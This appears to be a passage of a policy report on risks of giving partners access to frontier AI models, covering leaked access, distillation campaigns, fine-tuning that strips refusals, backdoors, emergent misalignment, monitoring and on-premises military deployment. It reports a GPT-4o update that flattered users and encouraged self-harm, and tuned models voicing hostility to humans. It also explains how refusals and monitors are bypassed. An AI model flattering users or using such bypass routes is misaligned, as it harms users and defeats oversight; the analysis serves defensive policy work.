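The number of people with access matters as much as the number of partners. Lindner estimated that thousands of people at the organisations in Anthropic's programme could probably use Mythos Preview, and concluded that a leak "was bound to happen". Suppose 2,000 people have access and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. Careful vetting lowers each person's chance of leaking access, but adding partners increases the number of people who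 have it.

Hurel and colleagues list defences against both problems, including hardware security keys. A hardware security key is a small device that holds a secret and uses it to prove the owner's identity at each login. A phishing site can't copy the secret, so the key blocks the most common way of stealing a password. In the Mythos case, however, it would not have stopped a contractor who had a genuine login and chose to share that access.

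Credentials that expire limit how long a stolen copy works. A seven-day credential would have expired halfway through the two weeks before the Bloomberg story, but a contractor who was still employed could have obtained another. Expiry works better against access persistence, where nobody renews the login because the evaluation is over or the employee has left. Hurel and colleagues add checklists for closing accounts when people leave and searches for dormant accounts.

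The most relevant defence is the principle of least privilege, which gives each account only what its task requires. The server keeps a list of the models that each credential may call and rejects requests for any other. With such a list, the Discord group would have received an error message even with the correct model name. A developer can also limit each partner's number of requests, the tools the model may use and the dates of access.

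Anomaly detection compares an account's activity with its usual pattern or its stated purpose. If someone suddenly uses an evaluator's login to build websites with a model meant for other organisations, that is suspicious even though each request is harmless. New locations, odd hours and simultaneous sessions are further signs. But evaluators and security researchers work irregularly, so a strict detector would raise many false alarms.

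Contractors' accounts can also have fewer safeguards than public ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but they did not run on these contractor chats until April 2026. Nothing published connects the chats to the Discord group. Still, someone who borrowed such a contractor's login during those eleven months would have faced weaker safeguards than a member of the public.

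### How distillation copies an ability

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model, so it requires neither a break-in nor the teacher's weights. Developers routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes an attack when a competitor collects the outputs in violation of the developer's terms.

Suppose a company wants its model to write better code. Its engineers prepare thousands of programming tasks, perhaps with the teacher's help, then send them to the teacher through an API and save the answers. They can then run the code, discard whatever fails, and train the student on the rest.

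Training turns each saved answer into a series of small prediction exercises. The student sees the task and the answer up to some point, and assigns a probability to each token, or fragment of text, that could come next. Its error on the whole answer is:

loss = −[log p(token 1 | task) + log p(token 2 | task, token 1) + …]

Here p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. The training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, which makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's answer. Over many thousands of tasks, the student may learn the methods behind the answers and apply them to new tasks.

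Answers that include the reasoning are especially useful because the student can learn the intermediate steps. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The student can also learn from the teacher's judgement without copying its prose. The student writes its own answers, the teacher scores them against a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning adjusts the student's weights so that its answers score higher.

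### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large-scale automated querying to distil OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues classify this as model theft, although OpenAI alleged abuse of its API, not a break-in. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of running such campaigns, saying that together they had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

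| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | How Anthropic traced the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against criteria, replies that avoid censored topics | Synchronised traffic and shared payment methods; request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
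| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched the company's product plans |

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Even a few weeks of early access through a partner would be valuable to a distiller that moves this quickly.

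A larger campaign followed. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. That averages at most 26 exchanges per account per day, which an ordinary programmer could easily match. A usage cap on each account would hardly have slowed the campaign unless it was low enough to restrict normal customers too.

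Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts. A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks innocent, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious. The company has built classifiers for such patterns and tools to detect coordinated activity, and it shares technical indicators with other developers and cloud providers. All the figures and attributions for these campaigns come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused and uses the findings to argue for export controls on chips. It expressed high confidence in the February attributions.

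Much of the traffic arrives through resellers, who give customers in China access to services that American companies don't offer there. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic bans an account, the network replaces it. Uren, drawing on research by Zilan Qian for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes sellers who forge identity documents or recruit people in poor countries to pass identity checks in person. Some also sell model makers logs of their customers' requests and the answers.

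The trade in logs makes distillation harder to detect from prompts. A student model can learn from conversations that thousands of genuine users held for their own reasons, without any of them sending the repetitive prompts of a distillation campaign. Similarly, if a partner such as a security firm saves its work with a restricted model, a rogue employee could sell the archive without sending an unusual request.

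Partner programmes have already attracted this kind of fraud. Anthropic listed security research programmes, educational accounts and startups among the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, and tightened its checks on all three. A partner's ordinary traffic can also hide copying, because a firm that scans large amounts of code automatically might plausibly send 150,000 requests, as many as Anthropic counted in the whole DeepSeek campaign. A limit on each partner's volume helps only if the developer bases it on the work the partner has described.

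### What the student learns and what it doesn't

Distillation transfers the abilities that the collected answers demonstrate, and AI companies routinely use it internally, which shows that it works. It is harder to establish how much the illicit campaigns gained. Anthropic says its rivals' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but it published no comparison of a rival's model before and after distillation. The shrinking gap between open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks is consistent with this claim, but equally consistent with good research at the Chinese companies.

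The teacher's system-level safeguards don't transfer, since they are separate programs on the developer's servers. Refusals can transfer, because a student trained on them will learn to refuse, but a distiller can delete them from the data or avoid the questions that provoke them. Anthropic considers it unlikely that distilled models keep its safeguards, though it reports no experiment. The DeepSeek campaign offers some indirect support, because its operators seem to have chosen their own models' restrictions. They had Claude write evasive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train their models to steer away from those subjects.

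This selectivity determines how much risk a partner's account adds. The account adds little risk for ordinary programming answers, which a distiller can already collect at scale through public accounts. The added risk comes mainly from working exploits and other material that the public safeguards block but a partner with reduced safeguards can obtain in quantity. The two kinds of ability overlap, though, since a model that gets better at programming will usually also get better at finding flaws in programs. In its letter, Anthropic warned that the Alibaba campaign would help Chinese companies reach the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview sooner, although the campaign ended days before Anthropic released Fable 5, its public version of a Mythos-class model.

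The student also doesn't receive the teacher's weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, showed that weights on a server aren't completely hidden. They recovered part of a commercial model through its API, but no one can run that fragment as a model. A distiller ends up with a different model that shares some of the teacher's abilities. Banning the distiller's accounts stops it from collecting more answers but doesn't affect the student.

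### Answers that nobody can recall

A model's answer can be dangerous even if nobody uses it to train another model. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Suppose an intruder had used the model to find one of these flaws first, on April 8, and Anthropic had cut off the intruder's access two weeks later. The intruder would still have known how to attack Firefox, and that knowledge would have lost most of its value only after Mozilla had fixed the flaw and people had installed the update.

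The software's maker can thus do what the model's developer can't, but only if it knows about the flaw. Anthropic used Mythos to find a vulnerability in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. An intruder who found such a flaw and kept quiet might be able to use it for a long time. Attackers also have a head start, because AI can find and exploit flaws faster than many organisations can repair them. Fortune (2026) connected this problem with the Discord intrusion.

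A leaked flaw adds less risk if others could have found it with tools they already had. More than 100 security experts and executives, in a letter opposing the June export controls, wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Many of them said they regularly used other models for security work. They had an interest in the outcome because they wanted the tool back, but if they are right, other people will find many of the same flaws anyway, and a leak adds the most risk in the weeks or months before they do.

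That reasoning applies less to systems that outsiders can't examine. The Associated Press reports that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems during government testing. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, said the model had broken into almost all of the systems within hours. A list of those flaws would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service even if it had an equally good model, because it wouldn't need to get inside the systems to search for the flaws itself.

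Partners accumulate such lists in their normal work. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators adopt rules for storing, transmitting and deleting the model's answers, and that contracts require them to destroy data. A thief who copies a partner's unpatched findings doesn't need the partner's API key and sends no requests to the model, so the developer's logs don't record the theft.

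## Fine-tuning access: changing the model without holding it

Fine-tuning access lets a partner use its own data to change a model that stays on the developer's servers. Companies mostly want this for narrow, repetitive work. Google Cloud gives classification, summarising and answering questions from documents as examples. A vetted security firm might train a model on 500 old incident reports so that it writes new ones in the same format. That training can also weaken the model's refusals, even if nobody at the firm intends it.

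### From upload to use

The firm first turns its incident reports into a training file, in which each example pairs a request with the answer the model should give. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. At this stage, the developer can refuse the firm, limit which models it may train, or inspect the file. But the reports may describe unpatched flaws in clients' systems, which would make the uploaded file worth stealing.

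An automated system then screens the file. OpenAI screens it when the customer starts a training job, and also screens the test data, according to *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar check for the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts. If that check finds violence, sexual content, hate or self-harm above a set severity, the job fails and the customer learns which category caused the failure. Microsoft wrote this guidance for models of the GPT-4 generation, and its four categories leave out hacking and biological weapons, which matter most with a partner's privileged account.

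If the file passes, the developer's computers carry out the training. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA expresses the change to a matrix W as the product of two much thinner ones, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072, less than 1% as many. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. According to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, it costs more but can produce better results.

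The developer keeps the add-on and can delete it without affecting the original model or its other users. A full update creates another complete set of weights, which the developer can also delete. OpenAI saves a checkpoint, a usable version of the model, after each of the last three passes through the training data. A developer that withdraws a harmful model therefore has to delete its checkpoints as well. Even a small add-on can make a model unsafe. Hurel and colleagues cite research in which LoRA undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

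Before the firm can use the new model, the developer can test it. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and scores its answers in the same four categories. If the scores are too high, the model never becomes available, and customers can't change the thresholds. Microsoft keeps only the verdict, which protects the customer's data but leaves a later investigator unable to see how narrowly a model passed. OpenAI also runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, according to its *Safety checks*.

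Finally, the firm receives a name for its model and sends requests to it through the API. The developer can run the same classifiers and keep the same logs as for any other hosted model. Microsoft filters both requests and answers. Customers can configure these filters, but not the tests before deployment. The developer can also delete the tuned model or close the account. OpenAI warns that a whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations.

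### Training on examples and training on scores

The firm would use its reports for supervised fine-tuning. In distillation, a model learns to predict a teacher model's answers; here it learns to predict the customer's answers. A screener can read those answers and get a fair idea of what the customer wants the model to do.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies tasks and a grader, a program or another model that scores answers. The service has the model attempt each task several times, grades the attempts, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's example is a model that answers questions about a company's security policy. Half the score depends on whether the model correctly chooses "yes", "no" or "needs review", and half on another model's rating of its explanation.

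This makes screening harder because the customer's aim lies partly in the scoring rule, so a developer has to inspect the grader as well as the tasks. However, OpenAI points out that reinforcement fine-tuning can't teach a model a task at which it never succeeds, since there is no success to reward. If the model succeeds once in twenty attempts, training can make success more frequent. Reinforcement fine-tuning access is therefore riskier for a model that occasionally completes a dangerous task than for one that never does.

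### Who can fine-tune which models

By late 2026 the leading developers offered little public fine-tuning of their strongest models. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new customers on May 7. On July 2 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027.

Those customers can't train recent models. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists only the GPT-4.1 family, which dates from April 2025, and OpenAI offered reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same age. Tuned versions shut down with the models they are based on. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini are due to shut down on January 14, so a model trained on the last possible day will normally work for about a week. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on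 the company's forum, one user complained of wasting money on such models.

In May, Microsoft went slightly further by offering reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini to customers generally and of GPT-5, released in August 2025, in a private preview. Through such previews, a developer can open a newer model to selected customers while the public service stays closed, so the public lists may not include everything partners can get.

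Google, by contrast, expanded access to fine-tuning. In April a customer posted *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* on its forum because none of those models could yet be tuned. By June the supported models included Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite as well as the older 2.5 Pro and Flash, according to StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026). The article's list of models does not include 3.5 Pro, despite the headline. Amazon Bedrock offers enterprise customers managed fine-tuning of Anthropic's Claude, according to the software company Tessl, which doesn't say which versions.

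Amazon also offers reinforcement fine-tuning of open-weight models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026). This adds little misuse risk, because anyone can download these models and train them without Amazon. The same reasoning partly applies to GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. AISI found that open-weight models lag by a few months on cyber tasks, so they have had ample time to catch up with it. Letting a partner fine-tune an unreleased or restricted model would add much more risk.

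### How training weakens refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known measurements. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API. They tested the model on 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The percentages below are the share of answers that scored 5.

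| Training data | Before training | After training | After training with safety examples mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | Not tested |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 23.0% (100 safety examples) |
| Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% | 19.7% (500 safety examples) |
| Dolly, a similar collection | 4.5% | 23.9% | Not tested |

Training on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The test instructions didn't overlap with the training examples, so the model had learned to comply with harmful requests in general rather than memorising ten answers. Training on the same ten examples raised the rate for Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 50.0%.

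The results for Alpaca and Dolly matter more for trustworthy partners, who would never upload harmful examples. Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may lose some of its safety training as it learns something else, or training that rewards helpfulness may conflict with its tendency to refuse. In further tests on Llama-2, larger adjustments at each step and smaller batches of examples generally weakened safety more. Malware and fraud were consistently among the categories where refusals weakened most. The security firm could therefore end up with a model that writes good reports but is also more likely to help with malware, and it might not notice until an intruder or a rogue employee asked for that help.

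These figures describe models from 2023 and may not apply to the models of late 2026. Later research confirms the general problem. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 checkpoints made from two base models and two datasets. Outside researchers can't easily repeat such tests on the strongest closed models, because public fine-tuning services don't include those models.

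Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues brought it to wide attention in 2025. They trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and found that the models also gave harmful advice and expressed hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to programming. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect is broad but uneven. A tuned model may therefore answer one question normally and the next one badly, so a short safety test could miss the problem.

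Zhang and colleagues tried different training schedules to find one that taught the narrow task equally well with less of the broader damage, but found no convincing example. Before the narrow training, they also recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while reading text) for each evaluation question, and could use them to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. A developer holds the weights and can read the activations, so it might be able to use these predictions to decide which questions to test most thoroughly.

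Emergent misalignment probably adds more to the risk of accidents than to the risk of misuse, because a generally erratic model is a poor tool for a criminal, who wants one that follows instructions reliably. Still, it gives a developer reason to test a tuned model well beyond the subject of the partner's data. The problem is especially awkward for a security firm, because insecure code is part of its ordinary work.

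### Defences and their effects

Screening training data works better with a more capable screener. Qi and colleagues ran three moderation tools on their 100 explicitly harmful examples, and the tools flagged 4% to 17% of the instructions and 17% to 27% of the answers. GPT-4, given the usage policy and a scoring guide, rated all 100 as maximally harmful. Harmful training data has still passed the screening of commercial services. No screener can find harmful content in a dataset such as Alpaca, because the loss of safety there comes from ordinary material.

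The developer can instead add its own safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, to whatever the customer uploads. This produced the improvements in the table. Against the 100 harmful examples, the first 50 safety examples cut the rate from 91.8% to 26.4%, and another 50 reduced it only to 23.0%. With Alpaca, 1,000 safety examples did no better than 500. The method costs little, and a hosted service can make it compulsory. But it left the model far less safe than before training, and Qi and colleagues did not thoroughly examine how much it reduced performance on the customer's task.

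Other defences prepare the model before the customer uploads anything, so that harmful examples influence it less during later training. *Antibody* (2026) proposes doing this with harmful requests paired with both refusals and compliant answers. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defences, sets out two results by which a developer has to judge such a method. The tuned model should seldom comply with harmful requests, and it should still perform well on the customer's task, because a defence that blocked all learning would prevent harmful tuning but make fine-tuning useless.

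After training, the developer can compare the tuned model with the original. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) uses an AI agent for this, which can read the training file and question both models before it assigns a risk level. For the security firm's model, the agent might ask both versions for code to break into a hospital's computer systems. If only the tuned version complies, that difference is evidence the agent could not have got from the training file or a single test answer.

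Such tests can miss a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that only a secret trigger activates. Qi and colleagues showed this with a backdoored model that gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of the ordinary test instructions and to 63.3% when the trigger was present. Even when customers are honest, safety scores can vary between training runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* studies how the scores change with the randomness of the model's answers, the random starting point of training and the number of passes through the data. A model that barely passes one test might fail the next, so the tests are worth repeating.

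Stricter checks also turn away legitimate customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that the company had rejected a file for GPT-4.1 models even though OpenAI's moderation tool found nothing wrong with it. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reported retraining a model with data and settings that had passed before, only for it to fail the safety evaluations. According to the reply in the thread, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, so the fault was probably in its tests. These are individual complaints and don't show how often this happens. But vetted security firms and biology laboratories are likely to have more trouble than most customers, because their legitimate data resembles the data the screening is meant to catch.

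The last defence is to monitor the tuned model in use. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) distinguishes trusted monitoring, in which an unmodified model inspects the requests and answers, from untrusted monitoring, in which the tuned model does so itself. Trusted monitoring has the advantage that the customer's data has not altered the monitor. Fine-tuning can also shift the internal activations that Anthropic reads with low-compute probes, so a developer would have to check that a probe still works on each tuned version. A separate classifier avoids this particular problem.

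### Does fine-tuning make closed and open models alike?

If a few cents' worth of training can remove a closed model's refusals, withholding the weights might seem to achieve little. Gomes (2026) makes a similar argument in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, that restricting the distribution of weights leaves a more fundamental vulnerability untouched. He notes that Qi and colleagues' attack worked on both the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight Llama-2, and concludes that any model with fine-tuning access has the same weakness, which he thinks includes most commercial models. Stanford HAI, a research institute, had earlier made a more cautious claim about the same experiments, that fine-tuning APIs bring the risk profile of closed models "closer to that of open models".

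The argument is right about model-level safeguards. Fine-tuning on ten examples damaged GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards even more than Llama-2's. Gomes also identifies a gap in European regulation. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification is significant, but removing refusals takes too little computation to meet any such threshold.

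But the experiments measured only what the model would answer. The developer of a hosted model can also monitor its use and withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses two OpenAI releases to show how this differs from releasing the weights. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and then restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month.

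Suppose somebody sends 1,000 harmful requests to a model after the ten-example training, and it complies with 88.8% of them. On a private machine, they get 888 harmful answers. If the developer hosts the model and its classifiers miss 5% of those answers, about 44 get through. If the developer also closes the account after the first 100 requests, about 4 do. The 5% is an assumption, and a skilled attacker would look for requests that the classifiers miss. But even if the classifiers missed half the answers, closing the account after 100 requests would limit the total to about 44.

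Gomes acknowledges that running models locally separates their use from the monitoring that cloud services provide. This undermines his argument that a shared weakness in training means restricting weights addresses the wrong problem. His claim about commercial offerings has also held up poorly for the strongest models, since a developer can decline to offer fine-tuning, as OpenAI is now doing, but can't withdraw that option from someone who already has the weights.

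Hurel and colleagues also don't separate hosted fine-tuning from direct editing of the weights in their risk ratings. They group both under write access, the ability to change a model's internals, which they class as the riskiest kind of access for an outside evaluator. They rate it high for manipulation of the model, bypassing of safeguards and use in real attacks. Their recommended controls include fine-tuning in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the altered model away from other systems, which suits hosted fine-tuning well. An expiry date on the tuned model, as well as on the partner's credentials, would be a sensible addition, because an intruder who finds an old model may be able to exploit its weakened refusals.

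The hosted service loses much of its advantage if the developer has relaxed the other safeguards. Fine-tuning can remove the model's own refusals, which stopped nearly all the blunt hacking requests in OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, and leave only classifiers and monitoring to prevent misuse. If the partner belongs to a programme in which classifiers only observe, nothing may block a harmful request. If the partner also has zero data retention, the developer may have no records to investigate. A developer that allows fine-tuning of a strong model therefore has good reason to require blocking classifiers and retained logs for the tuned version, even if the partner has exemptions for the original.

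The developer can also do the training itself, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6-Cyber. The developer then knows what data was used and can test one version thoroughly instead of a different one for each partner. This suits partners that need a model with fewer refusals. It is less useful to the firm with 500 incident reports, which would still have to give the developer its clients' secrets.

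## On-premises deployment: what remains once the partner runs the machines

A developer that hosts a fine-tuned model can still monitor and delete it. On-premises deployment takes away that control, often by putting the model on a network with no connection to the developer, and the partner or its contractor operates the safeguards.

Developers and partners publish little about on-premises deployments, and military ones are mostly secret. The best evidence comes from a lawsuit. In early 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to drop two limits on the military use of Claude. Anthropic sued, and both sides had to tell judges what the company could still do to a model already running on the Department's systems.

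### What Anthropic could do with Claude Gov

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, according to a March 2026 preliminary injunction ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Since March 2025 the Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Judge Rita Lin described this arrangement in the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* of August 27, 2026. A judge can grant summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, only if the parties don't dispute the facts that matter.

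Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude with safety training, live safeguards and a usage policy. Claude Gov has much weaker live safeguards. A monitoring program gives prompts a risk score, but it can't block requests or affect the model's answers, and Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores.

The usage policy for the Department was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Lin found that these limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

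Once the model is installed, it doesn't change, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. The Department and the cloud companies then test the new model before anyone uses it for real work. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and with human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests; it only responds to the Department's feedback and requests.

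Most of these details come from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an interest in showing that the company could not control the model. But the government didn't contradict him, although it was well placed to do so because the model ran on its own systems and those of its contractors. By the summer its lawyers were telling the district court that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern". The evidence that Anthropic lacked control is therefore about as strong as any public evidence on this subject.

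The lawsuit provides less evidence about theft of the weights. It concerned Anthropic's influence over the Department, so neither side had much reason to explain how well the contractors' machines protect the weights from being copied.

### Who would notice misuse

If an employee of a defence contractor, with a genuine login to the platform, asks Claude Gov for code to break into a hospital's remote-login software, nothing that Anthropic runs will check the login or stop the request. The model may refuse. If it complies, the monitoring program may record a high risk score, but that helps only if the platform's operator reads the score and acts on it. Anthropic won't learn of the exchange unless somebody reports it.

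The operator may deal with this employee better than Anthropic could. It knows what the employee is supposed to be working on, so it can quickly check whether the hospital is an authorised target. Organisations that do classified work also vet their staff and log what they do. But their security staff have less experience of how people misuse AI models. Anthropic can recognise a trick it has already seen on another customer's account, while the operator of an isolated platform sees only what its own users do.

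An isolated network also blocks most outsiders. The method the Discord group used to access Mythos Preview would not work on a network without an internet connection. It might work on the unclassified cloud systems for which government agencies have also authorised Claude.

Every platform that holds the weights is another place where a thief could copy them. Encryption and special hardware can make theft harder, but the developer has to build them in before delivering the model.

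The hardest case is a partner that uses the model for what it sees as its job but the developer considers misuse. Anthropic and the Department disagreed in this way. Anthropic thought that Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not caught up with what AI makes possible in surveillance. The Department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Whichever was right, the Department's view would have prevailed in practice, because its people and contractors ran the machines.

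According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Michael took this as a demand for a role in operational decisions. But if an officer hadn't called, Anthropic could not have blocked the request and probably would not have known about it.

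A developer without logs can find out about a breach only from people, and asking them can make the partner distrust it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company had raised the matter with Palantir, and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that the company had no objection. Michael still cited the question as a reason to distrust the company, and other suppliers may conclude that it is safer not to ask.

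### Ending access and fixing faults

When the government ordered Anthropic to withdraw its newest hosted model in June, the company could disable it, but it could not have done the same with Claude Gov, because only the operator can turn off an installed model. Anthropic could end the contract, go to court, or decline to supply the next model, but the installed copy would keep working in the meantime.

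The operator decides how fast to act. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology on February 27, the Office of Personnel Management, a civilian agency, announced an immediate block. The Department of War gave its own offices up to 180 days to remove the products. Defence contractors had built Claude into software they supplied to the government, and replacing a software component takes longer than blocking a website. A partner that depends heavily on a model will therefore be slow to give it up, even if it wants to.

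Faults also last longer in an installed model. If somebody finds a jailbreak that works on the hosted version of Claude, Anthropic can adjust its classifiers without changing the model. If an installed model has no blocking classifiers, the developer has to train a new model, which then has to pass the operator's tests. The developer could shorten this process by supplying a classifier as a separate program and sending updates for it, as antivirus companies do. The operator would still have to install each update, and could decide not to.

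The partner, and to some extent the public, is safer because the developer can't change the model remotely. A rogue employee at the developer can't quietly alter a model that has already passed its tests, and an intruder who breaks into the developer's servers can't reach the installed copy.

### The refusals that travel with the weights

Claude's training is the only layer of protection Anthropic shaped that still worked after delivery. Judge Gregory Katsas described two parts of it in the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic has disabled Claude from performing certain tasks, such as making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a constitution, a document of general principles that includes balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm.

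An incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, suggests that Claude Gov refuses less than the ordinary commercial model. In 2025 the commercial model declined some of the agency's prompts, which the district court attributed to the agency not having a specially tailored Claude Gov model. Anthropic solved the problem together with the government and the companies that supplied the service. It could respond because it heard about the refusals. People report refusals that stop them working, but nobody has the same incentive to report that a model has been too helpful.

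A developer has to decide what the model will refuse before delivering it. On its own service, Anthropic can give a penetration tester a more permissive setting than an office worker, and take it back if the tester abuses it. A single installed model has the same trained refusals for everyone who can reach it, unless the operator adds rules. If the developer loosens the training so that the model will help one team with cyber operations, it will also help a clerk who has a login.

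Refusals are also easier to get around when the developer isn't monitoring use. A user of Claude Gov can keep rephrasing a forbidden request without alerting Anthropic, and only the operator's staff might notice. Anyone who got past the protections on the weights could fine-tune the model to remove the refusals.

### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

OpenAI tried to keep more control. On February 27, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems. It published the main terms the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added to them on March 2.

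Under these terms, the model runs only in the cloud, with a "safety stack" that OpenAI operates, including classifiers it can update after deployment. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the model, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. OpenAI doesn't supply versions without safety training or install models on edge devices (computers at the point of use, such as one aboard a drone). Although the work is classified, the arrangement is closer to what this report calls monitored API access than to on-premises deployment.

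| | Claude's commercial service | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement with the Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer watch use? | Yes, within the limits of the customer's contract | No | Through its safety stack and cleared staff |
| Can the developer block a request? | Yes | No | Yes, through the safety stack |
| Can it change the safeguards after delivery? | Yes, at any time | Only by supplying a new model | Yes, by updating the classifiers |
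| How can it end use? | By suspending the account | By contract or lawsuit; the operator has to remove the model | By ending the contract if the Department violates it |

OpenAI wrote that its limits were "more enforceable" than those in Anthropic's original contract, and that other companies had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. The court record supports the second claim for Claude Gov. A developer with working classifiers and people on site would also plausibly notice more than one with neither.

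Amodei disagreed in a February 27 memo to his staff, which the news site The Information published in March. He called the safety layer that OpenAI and the Department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater" and much of what they had said publicly about it "straight up lies". The district court quotes these phrases because the government used the memo as evidence of Anthropic's hostility, and it doesn't discuss Amodei's reasons. Amodei wrote the memo before OpenAI had published the terms. He was criticizing a competitor that had just replaced his company, so he was as partial as OpenAI was when it praised the terms.

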